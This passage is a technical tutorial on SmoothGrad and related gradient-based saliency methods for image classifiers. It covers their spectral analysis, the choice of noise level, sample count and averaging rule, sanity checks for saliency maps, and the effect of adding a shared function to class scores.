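Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies, so the calculation for one ripple extends to more complicated scores. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* takes this approach. Differentiating the wave sin(kt) multiplies its height by k, which favours fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the height by exp(−k²σ²/2), which suppresses them. Together, the two steps multiply it by k·exp(−k²σ²/2). For waves of height 1 in the score, the heights in the slope are:

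| Wave in the score | Plain gradient | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(10t) | 10 | 10 | 9.95 | 6.1 |
| sin(100t) | 100 | 99.5 | 61 | 0.00 |
| sin(500t) | 500 | 441 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

The fastest wave contributes 50 times as much to the plain gradient as the slowest, although both change the score by the same amount. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 leaves only the slowest wave.

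For a given σ, the combined factor is largest at k = 1/σ, a wave that completes a cycle over about 6.3σ. Much slower waves contribute little because their slopes are gentle, and much faster ones cancel out. SmoothGrad therefore acts as a band-pass filter, which passes a middle range of frequencies. With noise of 10% of the range of pixel values, it responds most strongly to waves that take about 63% of that range to complete a cycle. So at the noise levels that Smilkov and colleagues preferred, the map mostly reflects broad trends in the score as pixels get lighter or darker. Changing σ shifts this range of frequencies, so the analysis can also help to choose the noise level.

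*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that any noise whose distribution has a density, not only Gaussian noise, suppresses fast variation. However, the paper plots its band-pass curve for squared gradients, and the curve does not match the result of squaring the gradients before averaging them. For the ripple at σ = 0.01, the curve implies that the sine term contributes almost nothing, but that term accounts for 12.5 of the average squared slope of 13.5. The factor k·exp(−k²σ²/2) applies to signed averages, where positive and negative slopes cancel.

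All these frequencies describe how the score varies as a pixel's value changes, which is not directly related to how quickly the picture changes from left to right. The row of weights 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 is as fine as a spatial pattern can be, but noise doesn't change it because the score is linear in each pixel. The clear sky has almost no spatial detail, yet the score varies very rapidly with each pixel's value, so noise changes its map a lot.

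The two kinds of frequency tend to go together. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* reports that networks are more likely to respond at high frequency to fine spatial details. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* adds a theorem for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. It states that the more rapid fluctuation a network's score shows as pixel values change, the grainier its gradient map will be. In the sky, for example, tiny differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels turned into large differences in the derivative. The proof approximates networks with simpler mathematical models called kernel methods, so the theorem needs experimental support for real networks.

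### Why deep networks have such slopes

The ripple is an invented example, and a real classifier may not contain one. The best theoretical reason to expect rapid changes of slope comes from Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each layer, set the weights at random, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next. They call such gradients shattered.

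A path from a pixel to the score adds to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is on. In a network with random weights, about half of the ReLUs in a layer are on for a typical input, and only about half of those are also on for a second typical input. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, which is about 0.001 after ten layers.

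Skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. They slow the fall in correlation by letting part of the signal avoid the ReLUs. With skip connections alone, the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, makes the correlation fall only in proportion to 1/√L.

These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorem also concerns pairs of inputs whose ReLU patterns overlap no more than chance, while the patterns of a photograph and a slightly noisy copy probably overlap much more. Shattering therefore makes it unsurprising that Smilkov and colleagues saw a derivative jump around in a trained network, but it does not predict how large the jumps should be.

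Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, treat SmoothGrad as a remedy for shattered gradients and try to remove its sampling error. They note that users normally take only a few samples, which limits the precision of the average. Their method, SmoothDiff, breaks the expected gradient down across the network and applies smoothing only at the non-linear functions that cause the shattering. They report that it is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad.

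More direct evidence that ReLUs contribute to the speckle comes from replacing them. SoftPlus is a function that resembles the ReLU but has a gradual bend in place of the sharp corner. *SmoothHess* cites a proof that, for a single neuron without a constant term, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus smooths the gradient in much the same way as Gaussian noise. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* tests this in whole networks by training the same architecture with each function. It measures the graininess of a map by its average spatial frequency, where lower values mean smoother maps:

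| Network | Plain gradient map | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, ImageNette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Same architecture with SoftPlus, ImageNette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

With SoftPlus in place of the ReLUs, the network's plain map was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and applying SmoothGrad to it changed little. We would expect this if sharp changes of slope at the ReLUs caused much of the speckle. But the SoftPlus network is a different network, so its smoother map does not prove that the speckle in the ReLU network's map was meaningless.

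The two larger networks in the table show that SmoothGrad does not help every network equally. It reduced the measure by 27% for the small ReLU network, by 6% for ResNet-50 and by less than 1% for the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. ResNet-50 has skip connections and batch normalisation, which slow shattering. The vision transformer uses a smooth function instead of the ReLU, but another comparison in the paper suggests that the rest of its architecture matters more.

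## Choosing the noise level, the number of samples and the averaging rule

A SmoothGrad map depends on the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies n, and the rule that combines the gradients. More copies bring the map closer to a fixed limit, so the choice of n depends mostly on how much computation is available. The noise level and the averaging rule determine that limit, so changing either can change how the pixels are ranked, even for the same image and network.

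### The noise level

The advice to use noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values is based on judging maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues made maps of five gazelle photographs at several noise levels, using 50 noisy copies per map. Too little noise left the speckle of the plain gradient map, and too much obscured the structure of the photograph. Noise of 10% to 20% gave the best balance for Inception, though the ideal level varied from image to image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* tried noise levels from 0 to 50% and settled on 5% to 20%.

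Strong noise can also stop the network from recognising the object. The average then consists largely of gradients of the gazelle score at images the network no longer classifies as gazelles. Recording the top class for each noisy copy makes this easy to detect. If most copies get a different label from the original, σ is probably too high for the map to explain the original prediction.

The noise percentages are relative to the range of values that the network receives, which is often not 0 to 1. Most ImageNet networks expect pixels with the average colour subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting range as −2.12 to 2.64, so 15% noise means σ = 0.71. Setting σ to 0.15 on these normalised values adds only about 3% noise.

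### How changing σ can reverse a ranking

Suppose that one pixel affects the score through the wave sin(10t) and another through sin(100t), and that both are at t = 0. Each pixel can change the score by the same amount. With σ = 0.01, their averaged slopes are 9.95 and 61, so the second pixel ranks higher. With σ = 0.1, they are 6.1 and practically 0, so the first does. For waves with frequencies k₁ < k₂, the order flips at

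σ = √[2·ln(k₂/k₁)/(k₂² − k₁²)]

which is about 0.022 here. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that such reversals can happen by considering pixels with equal total contributions, each at a single frequency. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one event.

The paper states the result for averages of squared gradients, but its proof uses the band-pass curve, which describes signed averages. Squared averages can still reverse, as a simpler example shows. Suppose the score has slope 2 for the first pixel within 0.05 of its current value and slope 0 beyond that, and slope 1 everywhere for the second pixel.

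| σ | First pixel, signed average | First pixel, squared average | Second pixel, either average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 1 |

With the squared average, the ranking of the two pixels reverses between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, so it can change even within the recommended noise range of 10% to 20%. At σ = 0.1, the signed and squared averages also rank the pixels in opposite orders.

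These numbers are all correct, because the first pixel matters more for small changes and less for large ones. The danger is that a user tries several noise levels and keeps the map that matches what they expected to see.

### Letting the classifier choose σ, or averaging over many values

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proposes two ways to spare the user this choice. One picks σ by comparing two curves. The first shows how much the classifier's score varies at each frequency, and the second shows how much of each frequency the map picks up at a given noise level. The method measures their agreement by cosine similarity, which depends on the curves' shapes but not their overall heights.

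The similarity is proportional to σ^(5/2) times the average squared gradient, so the user doesn't have to compute the classifier's curve. The user makes a map of averaged squared gradients at each of several noise levels, sums each map's values, multiplies the sum by σ^(5/2), and keeps the σ with the highest result. The same procedure can give one σ for a dataset, an image or even a pixel. For one example image it gave σ = 0.5, on a scale where the program blends noise into the image instead of adding it.

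This makes the choice of σ repeatable, but not necessarily correct. For a linear score, the gradients are the same at every noise level, so the factor σ^(5/2) always makes the rule pick the largest σ tested. The rule also picks the largest σ for the ripple from the previous section, because the ripple's average squared slope settles at 13.5. It picks an intermediate σ only if the squared gradients eventually shrink faster than σ^(5/2) grows. In a real network, they may shrink partly because the noise has hidden the object. The paper says that "optimal" refers to extracting the most information, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

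The other proposal, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over many noise levels, with σ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. It uses squares because signed maps from different noise levels could cancel out. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the σ at which each pixel's squared average is largest. A low σ suggests that the pixel's importance depends on rapid variation in the score, which a little noise would remove.

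SpectralLens averages over a range of σ, so the user has to choose the range instead of a single value. In the example with slopes of 2 and 1, averaging over σ from 0 to 1 gives the first pixel a score of about 0.65, which ranks it below the second, while averaging from 0 to 0.1 gives it about 2.8, which ranks it above. The method also takes more computation, since it needs enough noisy copies to cover all the noise levels. To check whether σ matters for a particular image, it takes less computation to make ordinary SmoothGrad maps at 5%, 10% and 20% noise and see which highlights appear in all three.

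### Noise that leaves the valid range

Gaussian noise has no upper or lower limit, so some noisy pixels end up darker than black or brighter than white. On a scale from 0 to 1 with σ = 0.15, a pixel at 0.5 is 3.3 standard deviations from either end and leaves the range less than 0.1% of the time. A pixel at 0.05 is a third of a standard deviation from black and falls below 0 in 37% of the noisy copies, and a black pixel does so in 50%.

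Zhou and colleagues took 1,000 random ImageNet images and made 50 copies of each with 20% noise. The noise pushed some pixel values outside the valid range in every image, and 12.62% of values on average. The training data contained no such values, so it doesn't constrain the network's gradients there.

Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level. If d is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, then

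σᵢ = d / [√2·erfinv((1 + c)/2)]

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function and c is a confidence level. At the recommended c = 0.95, this comes to d/2.24, and a pixel leaves the range at most 2.5% of the time. The pixel at 0.5 gets noise with σ = 0.22, and the one at 0.05 gets σ = 0.022.

In the examples Zhou and colleagues print, AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner and show more detail than SmoothGrad's. But AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall. If pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average σ would be about 0.11, compared with the 0.2 they used for SmoothGrad. Some of the extra detail could therefore come from the lower noise level rather than from keeping pixels in range. A fairer comparison would give SmoothGrad the same average σ.

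AdaptGrad also smooths dark and bright pixels much less than grey ones. A black pixel gets no noise, so only the noise in other pixels can smooth its derivative. The noise level can change a pixel's rank, so a dark pixel and a grey pixel in the same map are no longer directly comparable. The simplest alternative is to clip every noisy value to the valid range, but then the copies are no longer centred on the original image. With σ = 0.15, for example, clipping raises the average value of the pixel at 0.05 to 0.088. For most photographs, ordinary SmoothGrad at 10% noise is a reasonable compromise, but AdaptGrad is worth trying on images with large black or white areas, such as X-rays.

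### The number of noisy copies

The sampling error in each pixel's average is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of noisy copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. Averaging 50 copies instead of one removes 86% of the error, and averaging 100 removes 90%.

This matches what researchers have observed. Smilkov and colleagues noticed little change in the maps beyond n = 50, and Zhou and colleagues saw the map of a dog settle at around 50 to 70 copies. Some experiments use fewer copies to save time. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), which trains a copy of a network from its gradient explanations, used n = 10 in its experiments but n = 100 for the maps it printed.

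Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, give a formula for the number of copies that guarantees a chosen accuracy. If a pixel's derivative always lies in an interval of width R, the average is within t of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ when

n = R²·ln(2/δ)/(2t²)

The ripple's slope ranges from −4 to 6, so R = 10. The formula then gives 185 copies for the average to be within 1 of the limit with 95% probability. A standard extension of the formula gives 781 copies for all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image to be that accurate at once. Both numbers are for the worst case, but the ripple's actual standard deviation at σ = 0.01 is about 3.5, so around 50 copies are enough for a single pixel.

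For a real network, R is unknown. Binder and colleagues bound it for gradients by multiplying the sizes of the weights in all the layers, which gives very large values. For one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the class score backwards through the network instead of derivatives, their bound doesn't depend on the weights. This suggests that averages of LRP maps settle faster than averages of gradient maps.

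To test this, they averaged maps over two separate sets of noisy copies and measured the distance between the two averages, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. The distance was much larger for gradients than for LRP. On ResNet-50, after the maps were rescaled to equal size, the gradient distance was 2.2 times the LRP distance with 25 copies per set and 3.1 times with 100.

The results without rescaling also suggest that maps of squared gradients may need more copies than signed maps. For gradient times input, the ratio of its distance to the LRP distance barely changed between 25 and 100 copies, as the square-root law predicts if it holds for both methods. For squared gradients, the ratio rose by about half on all three networks. If the LRP distance halved, as the law predicts, the distance for squared gradients fell by only about a quarter. This is probably because a few noisy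 copies have very large gradients, and squaring lets them dominate the average.

Anyone can run a similar test on a single image by averaging the odd-numbered copies into one map and the even-numbered copies into another, then comparing the two. Patterns that appear in both maps belong to the smoothed gradient, while differences come from sampling. If the two half-maps have a correlation of r, the full map should have a correlation of roughly 2r/(1 + r) with another full map made with fresh noise. For example, an r of 0.8 gives about 0.89. If r is low, the map needs more copies.

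This test also helps explain leftover speckle. Zhou and colleagues still saw stray dots in the dog's map at n = 100 and attributed them to noise outside the valid range, but a tenth of the original sampling error also remains at that n. If the dots move when the noise changes, they are sampling error, and more copies will remove them.

### The averaging rule

There are four common ways to combine a pixel's gradients g₁, …, gₙ from the noisy copies. Suppose pixel A has gradients +3, −3, +3 and −3, and pixel B has +1 in all four copies.

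| Rule | What it computes | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean (the 2017 formula) | mean of g | 0 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | mean of the size of g, ignoring its sign | 3 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | mean of g² | 9 | 1 |
| VarGrad | mean of g² − (mean of g)² | 9 | 0 |

The signed mean ranks B first, and the other three rank A first. SmoothGrad-Squared always equals VarGrad plus the square of the signed mean, which gives 9 + 0 = 9 for pixel A and 0 + 1 = 1 for pixel B. The signed mean captures only a pixel's consistent effect and VarGrad only the variation in its effect, so SmoothGrad-Squared combines the two.

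Pixel A's gradients alone don't show whether it deserves a high rank. They could come from a small, rapid ripple that hardly changes the score, in which case the signed mean correctly cancels them. They could also come from a score like 3|x| at x = 0, where they cancel in the signed mean even though the pixel matters a great deal. Changing the pixel by about σ in each direction and measuring the score distinguishes the two cases.

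Squared gradients can't cancel when averaged, which helps if the aim is to find every pixel the network reacts to. But squaring also keeps the fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to remove, and it exaggerates contrast. A gradient three times as large as another becomes nine times as large, so a squared map can look sparser and cleaner just because the weaker pixels are fainter. Taking the square root of the average undoes the added contrast without changing how the pixels rank.

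VarGrad differs most from the others. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* expands it as a series in σ and proves that the series contains only higher derivatives, not the plain gradient. For example, if the score is f(t) = at + bt²/2, the gradient at a noisy copy is a + bt + bε, and its variance, b²σ², does not depend on the constant slope a. VarGrad is therefore zero for every pixel when the score is linear, however large the weights are.

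Like the series for SmoothGrad, this series misses the kinks in ReLU networks. For min(x, 1) at x = 1.5 with σ = 0.5, the series gives 0, but the slope is 1 in 16% of the copies and 0 in the rest, so VarGrad is 0.13. The main conclusion still holds, because adding a constant to every gradient does not change their variance. A VarGrad map shows where the slope is unstable under noise, so it can leave out a pixel with a strong, steady effect. It is better used alongside a SmoothGrad map than in place of one.

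The name "SmoothGrad" does not reliably identify the averaging rule, because software libraries have different defaults and papers use different rules. Binder and colleagues describe their experiment as measuring SmoothGrad's convergence, though their plain-gradient version averages squared gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* and *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* use the signed mean. A result about SmoothGrad in one paper may therefore not apply to the maps in another. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that studies should report a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it, and propose a ten-item checklist for doing so.

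### Turning the numbers into a picture

The steps that turn the averaged gradients into a picture can change its appearance as much as σ does.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If one pixel has the value 50 and most others are below 1, scaling the map by its maximum gives those others at most 2% of full brightness, and the map looks almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 map. Capping removes the differences between those pixels, so any numerical analysis should use the uncapped values.

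The gradient's sign can be useful or confusing, depending on the images. In MNIST, the digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient means that making that pixel whiter would support the class. In ImageNet, a ball tends to have negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer saliency maps for ImageNet photographs by ignoring the sign.

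Taking absolute values after averaging leaves a faint background, because negative sampling errors become positive and no longer cancel the positive ones. A pixel whose true average is 0 but whose standard error is 0.5 will show a value of about 0.4 on average. This background shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of noisy copies.

Multiplying the map by the image can add edges from the photograph that are not in the gradient map. It also hides pixels with the value 0. These are black if values run from 0 to 1, but close to the average colour of the training images if preprocessing subtracts that average. A map meant to show sensitivity is better without the multiplication.

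### Adding noise to the weights, and averaging positions

FusionGrad combines SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, adding noise to both the image and the network's weights. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) groups FusionGrad with SmoothGrad as methods that make explanations more stable by averaging over random samples. Its own method, Semantic Pullbacks, uses a formula to soften on/off decisions such as those of ReLUs, so it needs no repeated sampling.

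With noise in the weights, the average describes a family of similar networks, not just the one that made the prediction. That might help find features that don't depend on the exact weights, but it explains a particular decision less directly. It also adds a second noise level to choose. Zhou and colleagues say that NoiseGrad adds considerable computation without making the maps look much better, so there is little reason to start with it.

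WassersteinGrad adds noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does, but averages the resulting gradient maps differently. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* argues that noise can move the highlights in a gradient map as well as change their brightness. For instance, a max-pooling layer sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood, and noise can make a neighbouring value the largest. A pixel-by-pixel average then smears one feature over several positions.

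WassersteinGrad takes the absolute values of each noisy map and scales them to add up to 1. It then searches for the maps' Wasserstein barycentre, which is the map closest to all of them when distance is measured by how much brightness must move and how far. If one noisy map has a single bright pixel at position 10 and another has one at position 14, the ordinary average has two half-bright pixels, at 10 and 14, while the barycentre has one bright pixel at 12.

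Position 12 would be a good answer if noise had pushed a single feature back and forth, but not if the network uses two separate features, because neither map marked position 12. The barycentre also loses the signs, although a second version of the method restores them by multiplying the barycentre by the plain gradient.

The experiments examine how high-altitude wind affects a weather model's rain forecasts for Paris. Noise that worsened the forecast by less than 1% moved the centre of the gradient map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or about four to six grid points. WassersteinGrad's maps were far more stable than SmoothGrad's, but their scores on the paper's measure of faithfulness for forecasts five steps ahead were 0.762 and 0.757, well within the margin of error. WassersteinGrad also took about twice as long to run. The evidence that noise moves the highlights is good for this weather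 model, but this needs to be tested on photographs before anyone replaces the ordinary average.

### A default recipe

For an ordinary photograph and an ImageNet classifier, these settings are a sensible start:

1. **Set σ to 15% of the range of values that the network receives.** This is the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. Make maps at 5% and 20% as well, and don't rely on highlights that appear at only one level.
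2. **Use 50 noisy copies, and compare the two half-maps.** Fifty is where visible improvement usually levels off. If the halves differ noticeably, use 200 copies, which cuts the sampling error in half.
3. **Use the signed mean.** It cancels meaningless ripples and is the only one of the four rules that estimates the gradient of the smoothed function.
4. **Keep a running total of the squared gradients too.** This takes no extra passes through the network and gives both SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. A pixel that is bright in the squared map but dark in the signed map may be a case like 3|x|, so check how the score changes when the pixel does.
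5. **For display, take the largest absolute value across the three colours and cap the map at the 99th percentile.** Do not multiply by the image.
6. **Write the settings in the caption.** For example: "Signed mean of 50 gradients of the gazelle score, noise 15% of pixel range, absolute values, capped at the 99th percentile."

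## Checking that the map describes the trained network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, so it can outline a bird in a photograph without a neural network or any training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps of the same photographs, and some of the pairs looked strikingly alike. A viewer who sees the bird's outline in a saliency map may therefore credit the network with something that is only in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests to catch maps that mislead in this way.

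### Scrambling the weights or the labels

One test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. After each step, the tester makes a new map of the same photograph and compares it with the original map. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. If the map hardly changes even when all the learned weights are gone, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

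In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a network that had the same architecture but was trained on the correct labels.

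The tests used several measures of similarity between maps. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, using either signed or absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. A third measure compares the directions of local edges.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
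| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| SmoothGrad | Plotted, but the main text gives no verdict | Map changes substantially |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass the test and that Guided Backpropagation fails. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on SmoothGrad in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which revisits the test. Scrambling the weights changed the maps from every method they tried, including SmoothGrad, to some degree. One would expect this from SmoothGrad's formula, because if the score is linear, SmoothGrad returns the weights themselves, so random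 weights give a map of white noise.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended heavily on the measure. Their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the maps kept their signs. When absolute values were used, the correlation stayed high, and the bird remained visible after several more randomization steps. Both methods multiply by the image, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph, which is another reason not to multiply a SmoothGrad map by the image.

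### How an untrained network draws edges

Even without that multiplication, a convolutional network can produce outlines before it has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single convolutional layer, whose score is the sum of all the ReLU outputs. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which ReLUs near it are on. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the derivatives are all equal. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the derivatives there.

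For example, the arbitrary filter (1, −3, 1) can mark the edge in a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, where the 1s continue to the left and the 5s to the right. The filter gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 in the dark part and 5 − 15 + 5 = −5 in the bright part, so the ReLUs are off in both. Only the last dark pixel, with a 1 on its left and a 5 on its right, gives a positive value, 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The gradient along the row is therefore 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge.

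SmoothGrad does not remove this effect. With noise of σ = 0.4, the averaged gradient is about −0.2, 0.5, −2.7, 1.0, 0, 0. The edge is still by far the strongest feature, even though the filter is untrained. A crisp outline in a smoothed map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the object's shape.

### Why the tests are a poor way to rank methods

Many researchers have used the scrambling test to argue that one method is better than another. This asks too much of it.

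*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that ordinary test images can make a good method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. A trained network responds to the digit, and an untrained one may well do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. Correct maps of the two networks could then look similar. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

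They therefore built tasks in which the correct map is known and should change with training. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other photograph was irrelevant. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps both concentrated on the espresso, while maps from an untrained network marked both photographs.

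Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights, at least in some tasks. This doesn't justify using it on ordinary classifiers, where its maps barely vary with the class. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps by eye. But if both methods pass the test once the task is suitable, the test gives little reason to prefer either.

The similarity measures also reward noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method returning pure noise would get an excellent score. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero for unrelated noise, so the measured similarity is low.

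This puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage. Suppose a plain gradient map consists of a pattern with variance 1 and speckle with variance 3, and scrambling the weights replaces the speckle completely but leaves the pattern fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between the maps before and after scrambling is then 0.8/(1 + 3) = 0.2. If averaging over 50 noisy copies cuts the speckle's variance to 3/50, the correlation rises to 0.8/1.06, or about 0.75. SmoothGrad would look much less sensitive to the weights than the plain gradient, even though both maps contain the same underlying pattern.

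Hedström and colleagues observed the effect on ImageNet networks when they averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies before comparing them. The SSIM between maps from the trained and scrambled networks rose strongly for plain gradients and SmoothGrad but hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation. The largest difference between any two methods fell from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains part of gradients' advantage in the original test, but most of the difference between methods remains.

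Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers working, and wherever they respond strongly, the random layers above receive large inputs. Binder and colleagues consider a unit with two equally numerous groups of inputs, one with values ten times as large as the other. They calculate that if the larger inputs' total contribution is positive, the smaller inputs contribute more only about 3% of the time. If the lower layers' output doesn't depend on a patch of lake, no weights above them can make the score depend on it, so a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling.

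Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores because the skip connection carried the signal around it. The map barely changed, as it should when the network's output barely changes. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all. Scrambling from the bottom layer up avoids some of these problems because it destroys the strong responses first.

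Hedström and colleagues also tried a version of the test that needs no similarity measure. It computes the entropy of a histogram of the map's values and measures how much that entropy rises after all the network's weights are randomized. This reversed part of the 2018 ranking by putting Guided Backpropagation above both plain gradients and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best across networks and datasets, and in some settings SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. Because the rankings vary so much between versions of the test, none of them is a good basis for choosing a method.

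Researchers still use the test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, applies it to VGG-16 by giving the last three layers random weights. The maps from SplitLRP, one of the methods tested, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, a clear failure of the kind the test is good at finding.

For a SmoothGrad map, the similarity measure should keep the signs or be based on the top-ranked pixels. Maps of absolute values are never negative, so even unrelated maps overlap. With absolute Gaussian values, two such maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.64. The similarity can be even higher for smooth maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a smooth map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after complete scrambling, although the top 10% of its patches overlapped with the original top 10% barely more than expected by chance.

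It also helps to have a reference value from two SmoothGrad maps of the same trained network, which differ slightly when made with different noise. If these two maps have a signed rank correlation of 0.9, and the maps of the trained and scrambled networks have a correlation of 0.05, the map clearly depends on the weights. If both correlations are near 0.3, the maps average too few noisy copies for the comparison to mean much.

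Passing these tests shows only that the map depends on the weights or the labels. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and printed the resulting noise would pass both. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### A function that every class score shares

A map can depend on the trained weights and still show something that has no effect on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) demonstrate this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Add the same function g(x) to every class score:

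S̃ⱼ(x) = Sⱼ(x) + g(x) for every class j

Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change, but the gradient of every class score gains the gradient of g.

For example, suppose the scores for cat, dog and fox are 5, 2 and 1, and g is 3 times the brightness of the top-left pixel. If that pixel is white, with the value 1, adding g changes the scores to 8, 5 and 4. The probabilities are still 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, but the map for each class has an extra 3 at that pixel. Averaging over noisy copies doesn't remove it, because the extra derivative is 3 at every copy.

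The gradient of the log-probability avoids the problem:

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ

The probabilities sum to 1, so the gradient of g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This map fades when the network is confident, however, just as a map of the probability does. Dividing by 1 − p_c fixes that and gives the gradient of the log-odds:

log[p_c/(1 − p_c)] = S_c − log Σ_{j≠c} exp(Sⱼ)

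In the example, the log-odds map for "cat" is the cat gradient minus 0.73 times the dog gradient and minus 0.27 times the fox gradient. Class scores are usually preferred because the log-odds map mixes evidence for the cat with evidence against the other animals. To examine why the network chose "cat" over "dog", one can use the difference between their scores, which also cancels g. Either the log-odds or this difference can replace the class score in SmoothGrad without any other change.

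*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that someone could exploit this. It describes a VGG19 network altered so that the probabilities stay the same but the Grad-CAM map computed from the class score highlights the upper left corner instead of a football. The map computed from the probabilities does not change.

It is less clear whether ordinary training produces a misleading g. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the class scores also define a model of what images of each class look like. If exp(S_c) measures how typical an image is of class c, the gradient of S_c points towards more typical images. A map of this gradient could then outline a cat because the network has a good model of cats, even if it uses only the ears to tell cats from dogs.

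Srinivas and Fleuret tested this idea by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that improved the implied model of the images gave more recognisable gradient maps, and training that worsened it gave the noisiest maps. The network with the improved implied model had an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 78.0% for the standard network. These results support the idea that a recognisable map can reflect something other than how the network separates the classes. They don't show how much this affects a standard network, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why standard training would produce a good implied model.

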